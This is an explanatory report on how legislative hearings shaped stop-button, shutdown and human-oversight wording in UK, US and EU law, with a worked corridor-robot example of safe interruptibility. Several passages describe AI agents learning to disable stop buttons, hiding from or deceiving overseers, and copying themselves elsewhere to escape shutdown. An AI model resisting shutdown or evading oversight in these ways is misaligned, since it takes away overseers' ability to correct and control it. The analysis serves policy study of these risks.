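# How UK, US and EU legislators have used AI safety concepts heard in testimony since 2016

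## Hearings, evidence and the route from testimony to statute

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system pursuing something its makers never intended. Most of its ideas began in computer science departments and a handful of companies. Since 2016, researchers and company leaders have explained them to committees of the UK Parliament, the US Congress, American state legislatures and the European Parliament. Some now appear in law, such as the idea that a person should be able to stop an AI system in use. It is less clear whether these ideas kept their technical meaning, or whether the testimony is the reason they became law.

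Testimony is what a witness tells a committee, in person or in writing. Statutory language is the operative wording of a law. A bill contains the same kind of wording but binds nobody until it becomes law. Legislatures differ in how many steps separate testimony from statute, and in how much of that process an outsider can follow.

### UK select and joint committees

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject and reports on it. According to the House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses, an inquiry usually opens with a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. The committee often chooses its witnesses from those who respond. It then holds oral sessions of up to two hours, with no slides and usually no opening statements, because members prefer to go straight to questions. A transcript follows within a few days. A witness who wants to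 correct it sends a separate note, which the committee adds to the record.

The transcripts are detailed enough to show who understood what. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from the first session of an inquiry into robotics and AI, numbers the questions from 1 to 82 and names the member who asked each one. When an inquiry's final report quotes a witness, a footnote cites the transcript.

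The government has undertaken to answer each select committee report within two months, though the Institute for Government's *Select committees* notes that it often takes longer. Joint committees work in the same way, with members from both Houses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an AI inquiry in July 2025, and the UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* page lists its transcripts up to 9 February 2026.

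UK select committees do not amend bills. The Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019) points out that Westminster, unlike many parliaments, keeps them separate from the committees that scrutinise legislation. They can recommend a law but cannot require anyone to act. The UK therefore has the clearest record of what legislators heard, but also the most steps between testimony and legislation.

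### Congress and the state legislatures

Witnesses at US Senate hearings usually file a written statement at least a day ahead, summarise it aloud, and then take senators' questions, which committee staff have often drafted (Heitshusen, *Senate Committee Hearings*, 2017). House procedure is similar. House rules guarantee each committee member five minutes with each witness (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015).

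Five minutes is little time to explain a technical idea, and a member who misunderstands an answer may never find out. The fuller explanation is often in the written statement or in witnesses' replies to follow-up questions, so anyone judging how a concept fared needs to read those documents as well as the oral exchange.

Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days. Any transcript a House committee keeps must be substantially verbatim, but the committee has no strict duty to publish it. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), which assembled transcripts of 16,130 congressional hearings, reports that official versions come out between two months and two years late. It also describes a classifier trained to guess a questioner's party from the question alone, which was right 59% of the time, eight points better than always guessing the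 larger party. This modest result suggests that members ask some questions to make their party's case, so a member who asks sharply about runaway AI may have formed a view before the witness spoke.

Many hearings are not about a particular bill. To advance a bill, a committee holds a markup, a meeting where members debate and vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Outside witnesses normally don't take part. The committee may then file a report explaining the bill, which is a natural place to look for a witness's name.

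State committees tend to work more closely with the text of bills. A California committee usually hears one bill at a time. The bill's author presents it, a few supporters and opponents speak briefly, and the members vote, often on the same day. Staff publish an analysis beforehand that summarises the arguments and lists the organisations on each side. The legislature posts video of its hearings but does not routinely publish transcripts, so the staff analysis is often the best written record of the arguments.

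### The European Parliament

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then have to agree on a text. In Parliament, a committee takes charge of each proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and leads its negotiations. For the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the lead, with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as co-rapporteurs. The European Parliament's press notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) announced their first joint discussion for 25 January 2022. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that the Legal Affairs Committee had exclusive charge of some parts, including transparency requirements and human supervision.

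Under Rule 222 of the Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025), a lead committee may hold a public hearing of experts if it considers one essential to its work and the Bureau, which runs Parliament, approves. The rule refers to committee meetings "where a verbatim report is drawn up", so verbatim reports of committees are optional. Committees routinely produce minutes, which the European Parliament's *Minutes* page describes as a summary of discussions and decisions.

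On 21 March 2022 the two lead committees held a hearing on the AI Act with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The minutes, available in Swedish as the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), list everyone who spoke but do not record what they said, even in summary.

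Verbatim transcripts exist for some committees. An inquiry into car emissions had them, but the journalist Peter Teffer could not open them when he tried in October 2023. His correspondence (Teffer, 2023, *EMIS transcripts*) shows that officials first directed him to video recordings, then acknowledged a broken link, and finally sent the transcripts as attachments.

The working record of an AI hearing is therefore the video, any speakers' contributions that the European Parliament posts on its *Hearings* page, and whatever participants wrote afterwards. ALLAI's *Catelijne speaks at European Parliament on AI Act* describes the March 2022 hearing, at which the Dutch organisation's president, Catelijne Muller, testified. It is useful on her own points, including her warning that the proposal left out general-purpose AI, but it mentions Russell and Tegmark only by name, and ALLAI has an interest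 in presenting her appearance favourably.

After a hearing, members table amendments, the committee votes on a report, and negotiators take Parliament's position into trilogues. In these closed meetings, Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle most of the final wording. Parliament's rules oblige its negotiators to report back to their committee after each trilogue. For *Transparency of EU informal trilogues through public feedback in the European Parliament*, Brandsma (2018) checked whether they did by watching webstreams of the committee meetings that followed 96 trilogues in the first half of 2017. He found no timely public report for 52 of them, and for another 17 the report neither explained nor justified what the negotiators had done. The Internal Market committee received feedback on five of its six trilogues, and the Civil Liberties committee on five of its twenty. Those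 figures predate the AI Act by several years, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that trilogue documents should generally be open to people who request them. Even so, a phrase that first appears after a trilogue is hard to trace to any witness.

### The main hearings, 2016 to 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) describes the planned session as a "broad overview" of the state of AI, which suggests how new the subject was. By 2023 senators were asking company heads what rules they wanted.

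| Date | Committee | Subject and notable witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2016 | UK Commons Science and Technology | First session on robotics and AI, with Stephen Muggleton and Nick Jennings |
| 30 November 2016 | US Senate Commerce subcommittee | "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Autumn 2017 | UK Lords Artificial Intelligence | Evidence for a broad inquiry that reported in April 2018 |
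| 21 March 2022 | European Parliament Internal Market and Civil Liberties | The proposed AI Act, with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark |
| 25 January 2023 | UK Commons Science and Technology | AI governance, with the Oxford researchers Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Rules for AI, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus |
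| 25 July 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Principles for regulation, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
| Spring and summer 2024 | California Senate and Assembly committees | SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models |
| 17 September 2024 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Insiders' accounts, with Helen Toner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI |
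| 25 June 2025 | US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Competition with China, with Jack Clark of Anthropic |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Human rights and the regulation of AI |

### The laws and bills

The AI Act has the most detailed wording of these texts. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and robustness. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety law already covers.

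An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed that. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The articles on human oversight and robustness are law, but as of December 2026 companies do not yet have to comply with them. The Act also has recitals, which are introductory paragraphs that explain its aims. An idea that appears only in a recital creates no legal duty.

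American texts vary more in status. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a similar law on powerful models, in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and mainly organises federal research and standards work. The UK had no general AI statute at the end of 2025, and its committees have mostly produced recommendations.

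### Judging what became of a concept

Legislators can take up a technical idea with its meaning intact, narrow it by keeping only part of it, misread it by giving it a different meaning, or leave it out.

An invented case shows how to tell these apart. A hospital uses a system that predicts which patients will need intensive care. A witness tells a committee that such a system can lose accuracy even when nobody changes the software, because patients and treatments change while the system still relies on old patterns. She calls this drift and advises hospitals to keep checking accuracy on recent patients.

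Legislators have taken up the concept if the resulting bill requires hospitals to re-measure accuracy on recent patients at regular intervals and to suspend a system that falls below a set level, even if the word "drift" appears nowhere in it. They have narrowed the concept if the bill requires the same checks only in the first year after purchase. They have misread the witness if the bill requires suppliers to "prevent drift" by locking the software against any change, because a locked system is exactly the kind that drifts. They have left the concept out if no member responds and no clause deals with the problem.

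A good test of the clause is whether a hospital could fully comply with it while using a badly drifting system. The misread version would allow this indefinitely, and the narrowed version would allow it only after the first year. Members' understanding at a hearing also needs to be assessed separately from the statute, because a member may fully understand an idea during questioning and then write a bill without it. A finding that legislators left something out requires a full record, which European Parliament minutes do not provide.

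Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the testimony caused the wording. The most basic is timing, since testimony cannot have shaped a text written before it. For the AI Act, Parltrack, a database of European Parliament documents, lists a batch of committee amendments dated 13 June 2022, twelve weeks after the March hearing, and the committees' report dated 22 May 2023. But much else happened in those months, so the fact that the hearing came first proves little.

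Matching words are stronger evidence that testimony influenced a bill, especially when the phrase is unusual. But the witness and the drafter may have taken the phrase from the same paper or standard, or the committee's plans for the bill may have shaped the testimony. Christopher M. Davis of the Congressional Research Service notes that a committee may arrange testimony so that it "communicates the intent of the committee". A witness whose words match a later bill may have been invited because the chair already wanted that bill.

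A citation in a committee report shows that the committee used the testimony, but in the UK it doesn't show whether anyone drafting a law used the report. The most direct evidence is a drafter's account of where a clause came from, though this also calls for some caution because a legislator gains more from crediting an eminent scientist than from crediting a lobbyist who sent in a draft.

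## Interruptibility: the research result and what legislators heard

A learning system is interruptible if people can stop it without teaching it to avoid or seek the interruption. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program, called an agent, tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them and gradually shifts towards those that have produced the most reward. If someone keeps switching the agent off before it reaches a reward, the actions that led up to the shutdown will look like poor ones, and the agent can learn to avoid them even if it has no survival instinct and no idea what a switch is.

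In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong formally defined the problem and offered a partial solution. Orseau worked at Google DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied large-scale risks. Their opening example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, so the robot has more reason to stay in and sort boxes.

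Orseau and Armstrong warn that one obvious remedy, deleting the interrupted attempts from the robot's training record, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. If an operator steps in only when the robot is about to crash, for example, the remaining record will contain no attempts in which the robot came close to crashing.

### What "safely interruptible" means

In their solution, pressing the button temporarily replaces the robot's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, with another one, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". The press doesn't change the robot's reward or what it observes. To the robot, stopping looks like its own choice.

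Under this definition, an agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own policy does as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt the agent and any behaviour imposed during the interruption. Even if people have stopped it many times, the agent should act as though they will never do so again.

Safe interruptibility is a different aim from maximizing reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy that collects the most reward, given that interruptions will continue, is in general not safely interruptible. That policy may avoid the places where interruptions happen in order to collect extra reward, which a safely interruptible agent gives up.

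### A worked example

Suppose a robot gains 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step. The goal is three steps away along a corridor. At the start of each attempt, the robot chooses, without losing points, whether to go straight to the corridor or to spend two steps disabling its stop button first. If the button still works, an operator stops the robot at the corridor entrance in half of all attempts, and those attempts end with a score of 0.

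The direct path is worth 10 − 3 = 7 when nobody intervenes and 0 when the operator does, so it averages 3.5 if the operator intervenes half the time. The route that disables the button takes five steps and is always worth 10 − 5 = 5. A robot that maximises its average reward will therefore disable the button. With these numbers, it would do so whenever the operator stopped more than two attempts in seven.

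Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results in this example. Both keep a table that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action in each situation. At the corridor entrance, stepping forward is worth 7. When the operator intervenes, the override replaces "step forward" with "halt", so the return of 0 goes into the entry for halting and the entry for stepping forward stays at 7.

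Q-learning and Sarsa use these entries differently to value the earlier decision to head for the corridor. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the *best* entry in the next situation. The better of 7 and 0 is 7, which is more than 5, so the robot goes straight to the corridor and leaves the button alone. Sarsa adds the immediate reward to the entry for the action the robot *actually took* next. Half the time that was halting, so its estimate settles at ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5, which is less than 5, and the robot learns to disable the button.

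Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the robot is doing something else. Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning it learns the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including the operator's overrides.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a small change that fixes Sarsa. The modified version updates its estimate using the action the robot's own policy would choose next, even if an override prevents that action. In the corridor, the policy would choose to step forward, so the estimate rises to 7 and the robot leaves the button alone.

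All of this depends on recording the interruption as an override. Suppose the operator cuts the power instead, and the record shows that the robot stepped forward and then received nothing. The return of 0 lowers the value of stepping forward to 3.5, so even Q-learning chooses the button.

| Learning method | How the record treats the interruption | Value of direct path | Value of disabling button first | What the robot learns |
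|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Override of the robot's action | 7 | 5 | Leaves the button alone |
| Sarsa | Override of the robot's action | 3.5 | 5 | Disables the button |
| Sarsa with the change | Override of the robot's action | 7 | 5 | Leaves the button alone |
| Q-learning | Part of the task | 3.5 | 5 | Disables the button |

The Q-learning robot that leaves the button alone is still stopped half the time, so it earns 3.5 per attempt instead of the 5 it could have earned. The table lists the reward each method estimates. For a safely interruptible learner, this estimate differs by design from the reward it will receive.

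*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes a very similar problem. An agent has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor, where people often need to turn it off to stop it colliding with workers. The agent can use a button to prevent the shutdown. The paper classes Q-learning as safely interruptible, but not Sarsa or policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards whatever earns more reward. It says a simple modification can sometimes make these methods safely interruptible too.

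### How far the result reaches

Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee assumes that the designers have already given the agent the right reward. Their proof for Q-learning also assumes a world with a finite number of situations, where the agent can always get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The guarantee covers the behaviour the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while it is still learning.

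The proof also depends on a button that sometimes fails by design, which few people who ask for an off switch have in mind. If people always stop an agent at the same spot, it never finds out what lies beyond. The proof therefore allows some early presses to have no effect, with the chance of success rising towards certainty as the agent learns. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper proposing a different approach to interruption, points out that the method works only if this chance rises slowly enough. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, with its constant at the highest permitted value, about one press in fourteen would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration.

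Later work also changed the explanation of why some learners ignore interruptions. A learner's response depends on whether the quantity its algorithm optimises includes the effect of the overrides. Earlier experiments, in which Q-learning ignored interruptions and Sarsa adapted to them, had suggested that the cause was the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt show that this difference does not predict the outcome, since the changed version of Sarsa is still on-policy but ends up behaving like Q-learning.

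Methods that judge a whole policy only by its total reward, such as evolution strategies, do include that effect. Langlois and Everitt find that these methods give an agent two kinds of incentive to get round its overseers. It may seek situations where they have less control, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. It may also adapt its policy so that the override never triggers, for example by looking harmless to an overseer who inspects its internal workings. Ignoring overrides has a drawback too, because an agent that takes no account of changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors, which also changes what its actions do.

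In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a different approach in a model they called the off-switch game. Orseau and Armstrong try to make an agent indifferent to interruption, whereas the game gives it a reason to keep the switch working. Suppose a robot is considering a plan that is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the owner decide, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, which is worth 3 on average, so the robot does best by letting the owner control the switch.

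That reason disappears if the robot is already certain what the plan is worth. It also weakens if the owner makes mistakes. With these numbers, an owner who decides wrongly more than 40% of the time is worse than no owner. Russell later testified in Brussels and Washington.

None of these proofs covers language-model agents, which use text-generating models to carry out tasks with software tools. Developers commonly use policy-gradient methods in the later stages of training such models, and those methods do not have the property by default. The robot in the corridor can learn about the button only from its own attempts, but a language model's training text describes off switches, and its instructions may mention one. The model could act on that knowledge even if nobody had ever interrupted it, so preventing it from learning from past interruptions would not be enough.

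### The "kill switch" in the 2016 inquiry

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group with which Armstrong was also affiliated, announced the paper on 1 June 2016, in the middle of a parliamentary inquiry. In *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), MIRI presented it as a new approach to corrigibility, the broader aim of building systems that do not resist correction.

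A week earlier, on 24 May, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had held its first session on robotics and AI. Jim Dowd raised the public's fear of creating something "that we may not be able to control", and Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that regulation and proper checking should put such fears aside. Chris Green asked about an AI version of the dead man's handle, the device that stops a train if the driver lets go. Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons, gave the example of a weapon that deactivates itself when it detects a red cross on a vehicle. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Armstrong's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that a human should be meaningfully involved in any sufficiently important decision. None of these answers mentioned that a machine might learn to get round its own off switch.

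Three members of the committee visited DeepMind on 6 June, five days after MIRI's announcement, and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. The annex to the committee's final report summarises the discussion. Under safety, it mentions "safe exploration", or letting a system learn by trial and error without trying anything dangerous. It does not mention interruption, but the summary is short, so someone may still have brought it up.

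Two days later the BBC reported that Google was developing a "kill switch" for AI. No member or witness mentioned the story when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held its second session almost three weeks later, on 28 June, though two questions offered good opportunities to raise it. Tania Mathias asked how anyone could verify that a system which learns and adapts was still working as intended. Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, said the field had neglected the question but was making progress. Green asked how to prevent unwanted behaviour from emerging in an autonomous system. Mike Wilson of the robot manufacturer ABB said that people programmed and controlled all manufacturing robots at the time, and mentioned the fail-safe mechanisms in nuclear plants.

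Interruptibility nevertheless appears in paragraph 42 of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's final report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. The committee wrote that DeepMind was reportedly working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", code to ensure that people could repeatedly and safely interrupt an AI system without the system "learning how to avoid or manipulate these interventions". It cited the BBC story in a footnote.

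DeepMind had sent the committee written evidence, which the report cites on the game of Go and on digital skills. For the kill switch, however, the report cites the BBC's news website. This suggests that DeepMind's submission did not discuss the subject, though the committee's staff may have found the BBC's wording easier to use. The quoted definition closely resembles an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, which refers to repeated, safe interruption by "human or automatic overseers". The definition therefore probably reached the report from the researchers' own publicity, through a journalist, rather than from the oral witnesses.

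"Kill switch" is a poor name for the idea because it puts the focus on the device and suggests stopping a machine for good. The research is about what a machine learns from being stopped, given that people already have a way to stop it. A robot that people switch off once and scrap can't learn from the experience. The difficulty arises when people switch a robot on again and it goes on learning, which is why the word "repeatedly" is so important in the definition.

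The committee printed that definition straight after the nickname, so a careful reader would get the right idea. Paragraph 42 is a fair simplification, with two faults. It implies that the code would work for AI systems in general, but the proof covers only particular learning methods under particular conditions. It also presents the work as an example of progress in verification, which means checking that a finished system meets its specification. But designers have to build interruptibility into the way a system learns, and a test of the finished system could easily miss its absence.

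The difference between the nickname and the definition would matter more in a law, because a company could meet a "kill switch" requirement by fitting a red button to the Sarsa robot in the worked example, even though the robot would then learn to disable the button. That robot would not meet the definition in paragraph 42. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, among other things, but none of its recommendations to the government concerns interruption. Later laws do contain stop-button and shutdown clauses.

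### "Pull the plug" in January 2023

The subject came up again on 25 January 2023, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI. Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, warned members that an AI system more capable than people might seize control of the process that rewards it. Stephen Metcalfe, who had started Parliament's all-party group on AI in 2016 and still co-chaired it, then asked how people could control a system whose reasoning they could not inspect. He also said of Cohen's scenario, "surely we can just pull the plug?"

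Cohen agreed that this would work for the systems of the day. But he said that a system much more capable than people would presumably avoid arousing suspicion while they could still stop it. It might first copy itself to a computer that nobody knew about, which would make pulling the plug much harder.

Metcalfe thought the scenario unrealistic. "Let's not go down that rabbit hole too much," he said, and asked instead about repeatability, meaning whether a system gives the same result each time. Cohen said repeatability was worth having in some settings, but that running a system through many tests would not help much against the dangers that worried him.

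Cohen's argument differs from Orseau and Armstrong's. Their robot avoids the button because past interruptions have lowered its estimates of what certain actions are worth, whereas Cohen described a system that plans ahead and may never have been interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an idealised agent, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable world, can be made safely interruptible. This shows that such a design is possible, but not that a system built differently would be safely interruptible. Cohen was concerned with particular designs. He told the committee that the danger came from a specific class of algorithms, those that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world.

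Metcalfe's question reasonably described AI in January 2023, as Cohen confirmed in his first words. It is misleading as a general rule because stopping a machine can take more than access to its power supply. In the worked example, even a simple robot can learn that a working stop button reduces its reward. Cutting the power may be the worst way to interrupt such a robot because, unless it is specially designed, the interruption counts against whatever it was trying to do.

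Metcalfe's refusal to continue is harder to call a misreading, because he seems to have understood Cohen's answer and judged the scenario too unlikely to deserve the committee's time. Leaving the concept out somewhat weakened his own line of questioning, since he had asked for a means of control and Cohen was explaining when one such means would fail.

The committee as a whole did not dismiss the danger. A few questions later, Aaron Bell asked Cohen whether it could realistically become a problem within 30 years, comparing it with the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe. Cohen said it could, and that closer examination had dispelled the worry about CERN but not this one. Bell then asked whether global regulation could realistically prevent it, and Cohen thought it could if countries came to share an understanding of the risk. Osborne, who was giving evidence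 again, also called the bleak scenario realistic and warned of arms races between countries and between technology companies.

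## Stop buttons, shutdown duties and human oversight in law

Legislators who want people to be able to stop an AI system must decide whether to require a switch, a working procedure or interruptibility. A working procedure means that someone can halt the system in practice and has settled in advance when to do it. Interruptibility means that the system does not resist being stopped. A system can easily meet one of these requirements and fail another, as the corridor robot with the disabled stop button did.

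### "Kill switches" for robots

On 16 February 2017, four months after the Commons committee published its paragraph on DeepMind's "kill switch", the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the Commission to propose legislation. Its annex includes a "licence" under which robot designers should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". EUbusiness, reporting on the committee stage, described their purpose as turning robots off in emergencies.

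This wording covers little more than a switch. "Obvious" means that the person who needs the switch should be able to find it, and a designer could argue from the reference to design objectives that one shouldn't be fitted. Nobody had to comply, because Parliament could only use the resolution to ask the Commission for a proposal, and the code of conduct in the annex is voluntary by its own terms.

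This line does not mention learning, though other parts of the resolution do. The resolution lists learning from experience as an optional characteristic of a "smart robot" and warns that robots with this ability will interact with their surroundings in unforeseeable ways. MEPs applied this warning to liability, meaning who pays when a robot causes damage, but not to the switch.

The annex comes closer to regulating behaviour under "reversibility", where it describes a model for informing a robot which of its actions it can undo and how. Such a robot would be easier to correct, but it might still not let anyone interrupt it. Paragraph 3 of the resolution is far more ambitious, calling it essential to guarantee human control over intelligent machines "at all times", but it gives no method.

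Parliament drew up the charter with the help of its own Scientific Foresight Unit, which advises members on technology. The kill-switch line therefore more likely came from in-house research than from witness testimony.

### The AI Act's stop button

The AI Act turned a similar idea into a legal duty. Under Article 14, the companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems are mostly those for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 14 affects a general-purpose model, however powerful, only when someone builds it into a system for one of these purposes.

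*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires suppliers to give overseers a way to step in while a system is running, or to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Whichever method the supplier chooses, it must leave the system in "a safe state". Most of this wording was in the Commission's April 2021 proposal, but negotiators changed several details.

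| Subject | Commission proposal, 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | A "stop" button or similar procedure | The same, but the system must be able to halt in a safe state |
| Understanding the system | Overseers "fully understand" its capacities and limitations | Overseers "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Extent of the duty | As appropriate to the circumstances | As appropriate and proportionate |
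| Remote biometric identification | Two people verify a match before anyone acts on it | Two competent, trained people with authority verify it separately, with possible exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum work |

The "safe state" wording is a technical improvement. Cutting the power to a driverless lorry on a motorway would stop its software but leave it moving with nobody in control, whereas a safe stop would bring it to rest at the roadside. The European Parliament added this wording to its negotiating position in June 2023, along with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk. The final text kept the wording but dropped the exception.

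Experts probably influenced the stop button clause through the Commission's own expert group on AI, which met before there was a bill. The group's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* included a checklist question on whether developers had provided a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. The button itself cannot have come from the hearing with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark in March 2022, because the Commission had published it eleven months earlier.

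Article 14 does not mention a system that learns to avoid its stop button. Its first paragraph could still cover one, since people cannot "effectively" oversee a system that has disabled the means of stopping it, and the duty applies throughout the period of use. But the clause on the button describes how the supplier must provide the system to its customer, so a supplier could argue that the button worked on delivery. To detect the problem, a regulator would have to test the system after it had been interrupted some number of times, and the article does not mention such a test.

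### California's "full shutdown"

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, instead applied to developers of the most expensive models, whatever people used them for. The version passed in August 2024, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training such a model. The developer also had to write a safety protocol detailing the conditions under which it would do so. When shutting a model down, it had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

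The bill therefore required a working shutdown procedure but let the developer choose the switch. Defining what had to stop was harder, and the definition changed twice in the summer of 2024.

The version that reached the Assembly's privacy committee in June defined a full shutdown as halting the model and all its copies and derivatives on certain computers, including those held by the developer or by anyone operating a large computing cluster. This was a serious problem for open-source developers, who publish a model's weights (the numbers it has learned in training) so that others can download and run it. They would have no means of stopping a copy that a stranger ran in a commercial data centre. An exception for some standard licences seemed intended to solve this, but its wording was hard to follow.

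*SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection to the bill. The chamber wrote that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". It called the bill's exception difficult to interpret and insufficient.

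The committee's amendment redefined a full shutdown as halting any of three things: the training of a covered model, the model itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, developers were no longer responsible for shutting down copies on other people's computers. Staff explained that developers could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

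The new definition covered stopping "any" of the items, so a developer that could halt training but not a finished model might have claimed to comply. The final version changed "any" to "all" and applied the test of developer control to the original model as well as to its derivatives.

At the hearing, Ronak Daylami of CalChamber acknowledged that the amendments clarified the shutdown duty but said fundamental flaws remained. She objected that a developer might have to shut down harmless products built on a model along with dangerous ones, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). A witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company worried that small firms could lose the large model they depended on because other people had misused it.

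The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that the duty now extended "only over those models you control". She said the open-source community had asked the committee how a developer could control a model once it was out of its hands. Her account is good evidence that outside objections narrowed the wording of the duty, though they did so before the hearing.

No one at the hearing asked whether a model might work against its own shutdown. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, was there to answer technical questions, but the only member who questioned him asked how long safety tests take. The committee's staff analysis, however, opens with a letter warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", and later says that developers need shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control".

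That last phrase is close to a contradiction. If a model copied itself to a computer its developer didn't know about, as Michael Cohen had described to MPs the year before, the developer would no longer control that copy. On a literal reading of the final definition, the developer therefore need not be able to stop it. The wording protected people who publish a model deliberately, but it would also have excluded a stolen or escaped copy. Other parts of the bill addressed escape by requiring security measures and classing the escape of a model's weights as a safety incident, but these could not halt a copy already running elsewhere.

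In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to Wiener that still objected to the bill's treatment of open-source models, warning of "unintended consequences." Newsom vetoed the bill the next month and, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), convened a working group to design a new framework. SB 53, the law that followed, has no full-shutdown duty.

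### Copied models and large numbers of agents

| Text | Switch | Working procedure | System that does not resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 resolution (not binding) | Yes, if consistent with the design | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 (enacted, not yet applicable) | Yes, or a similar procedure | Yes, for people overseeing the system in use | Not stated, though "effectively" may imply it |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Any method | Yes, with written conditions for using it | Not stated |

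How well these provisions would work depends on where a model is running. For example, a company might download an open-source model, turn it into a system for ranking job applicants and sell it to employers. Under Article 14, the company must give each employer a way to stop the system that employer uses. That works well if one employer's system misbehaves, but if the model has a dangerous flaw that affects every user, somebody has to tell all the employers, and each has to stop its system separately.

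SB 1047 would not have helped with those copies either, because the original developer did not control them. The June definition, which the committee later changed, might have required the developer to halt copies in other companies' data centres, but no developer can recall a file that strangers have downloaded. Anyone who runs a copy can also remove a software switch. To be able to shut down every copy, a developer must keep the weights to itself. The dispute over wording was therefore also about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of the most powerful models, and the amendment implicitly settled that question in favour of publication.

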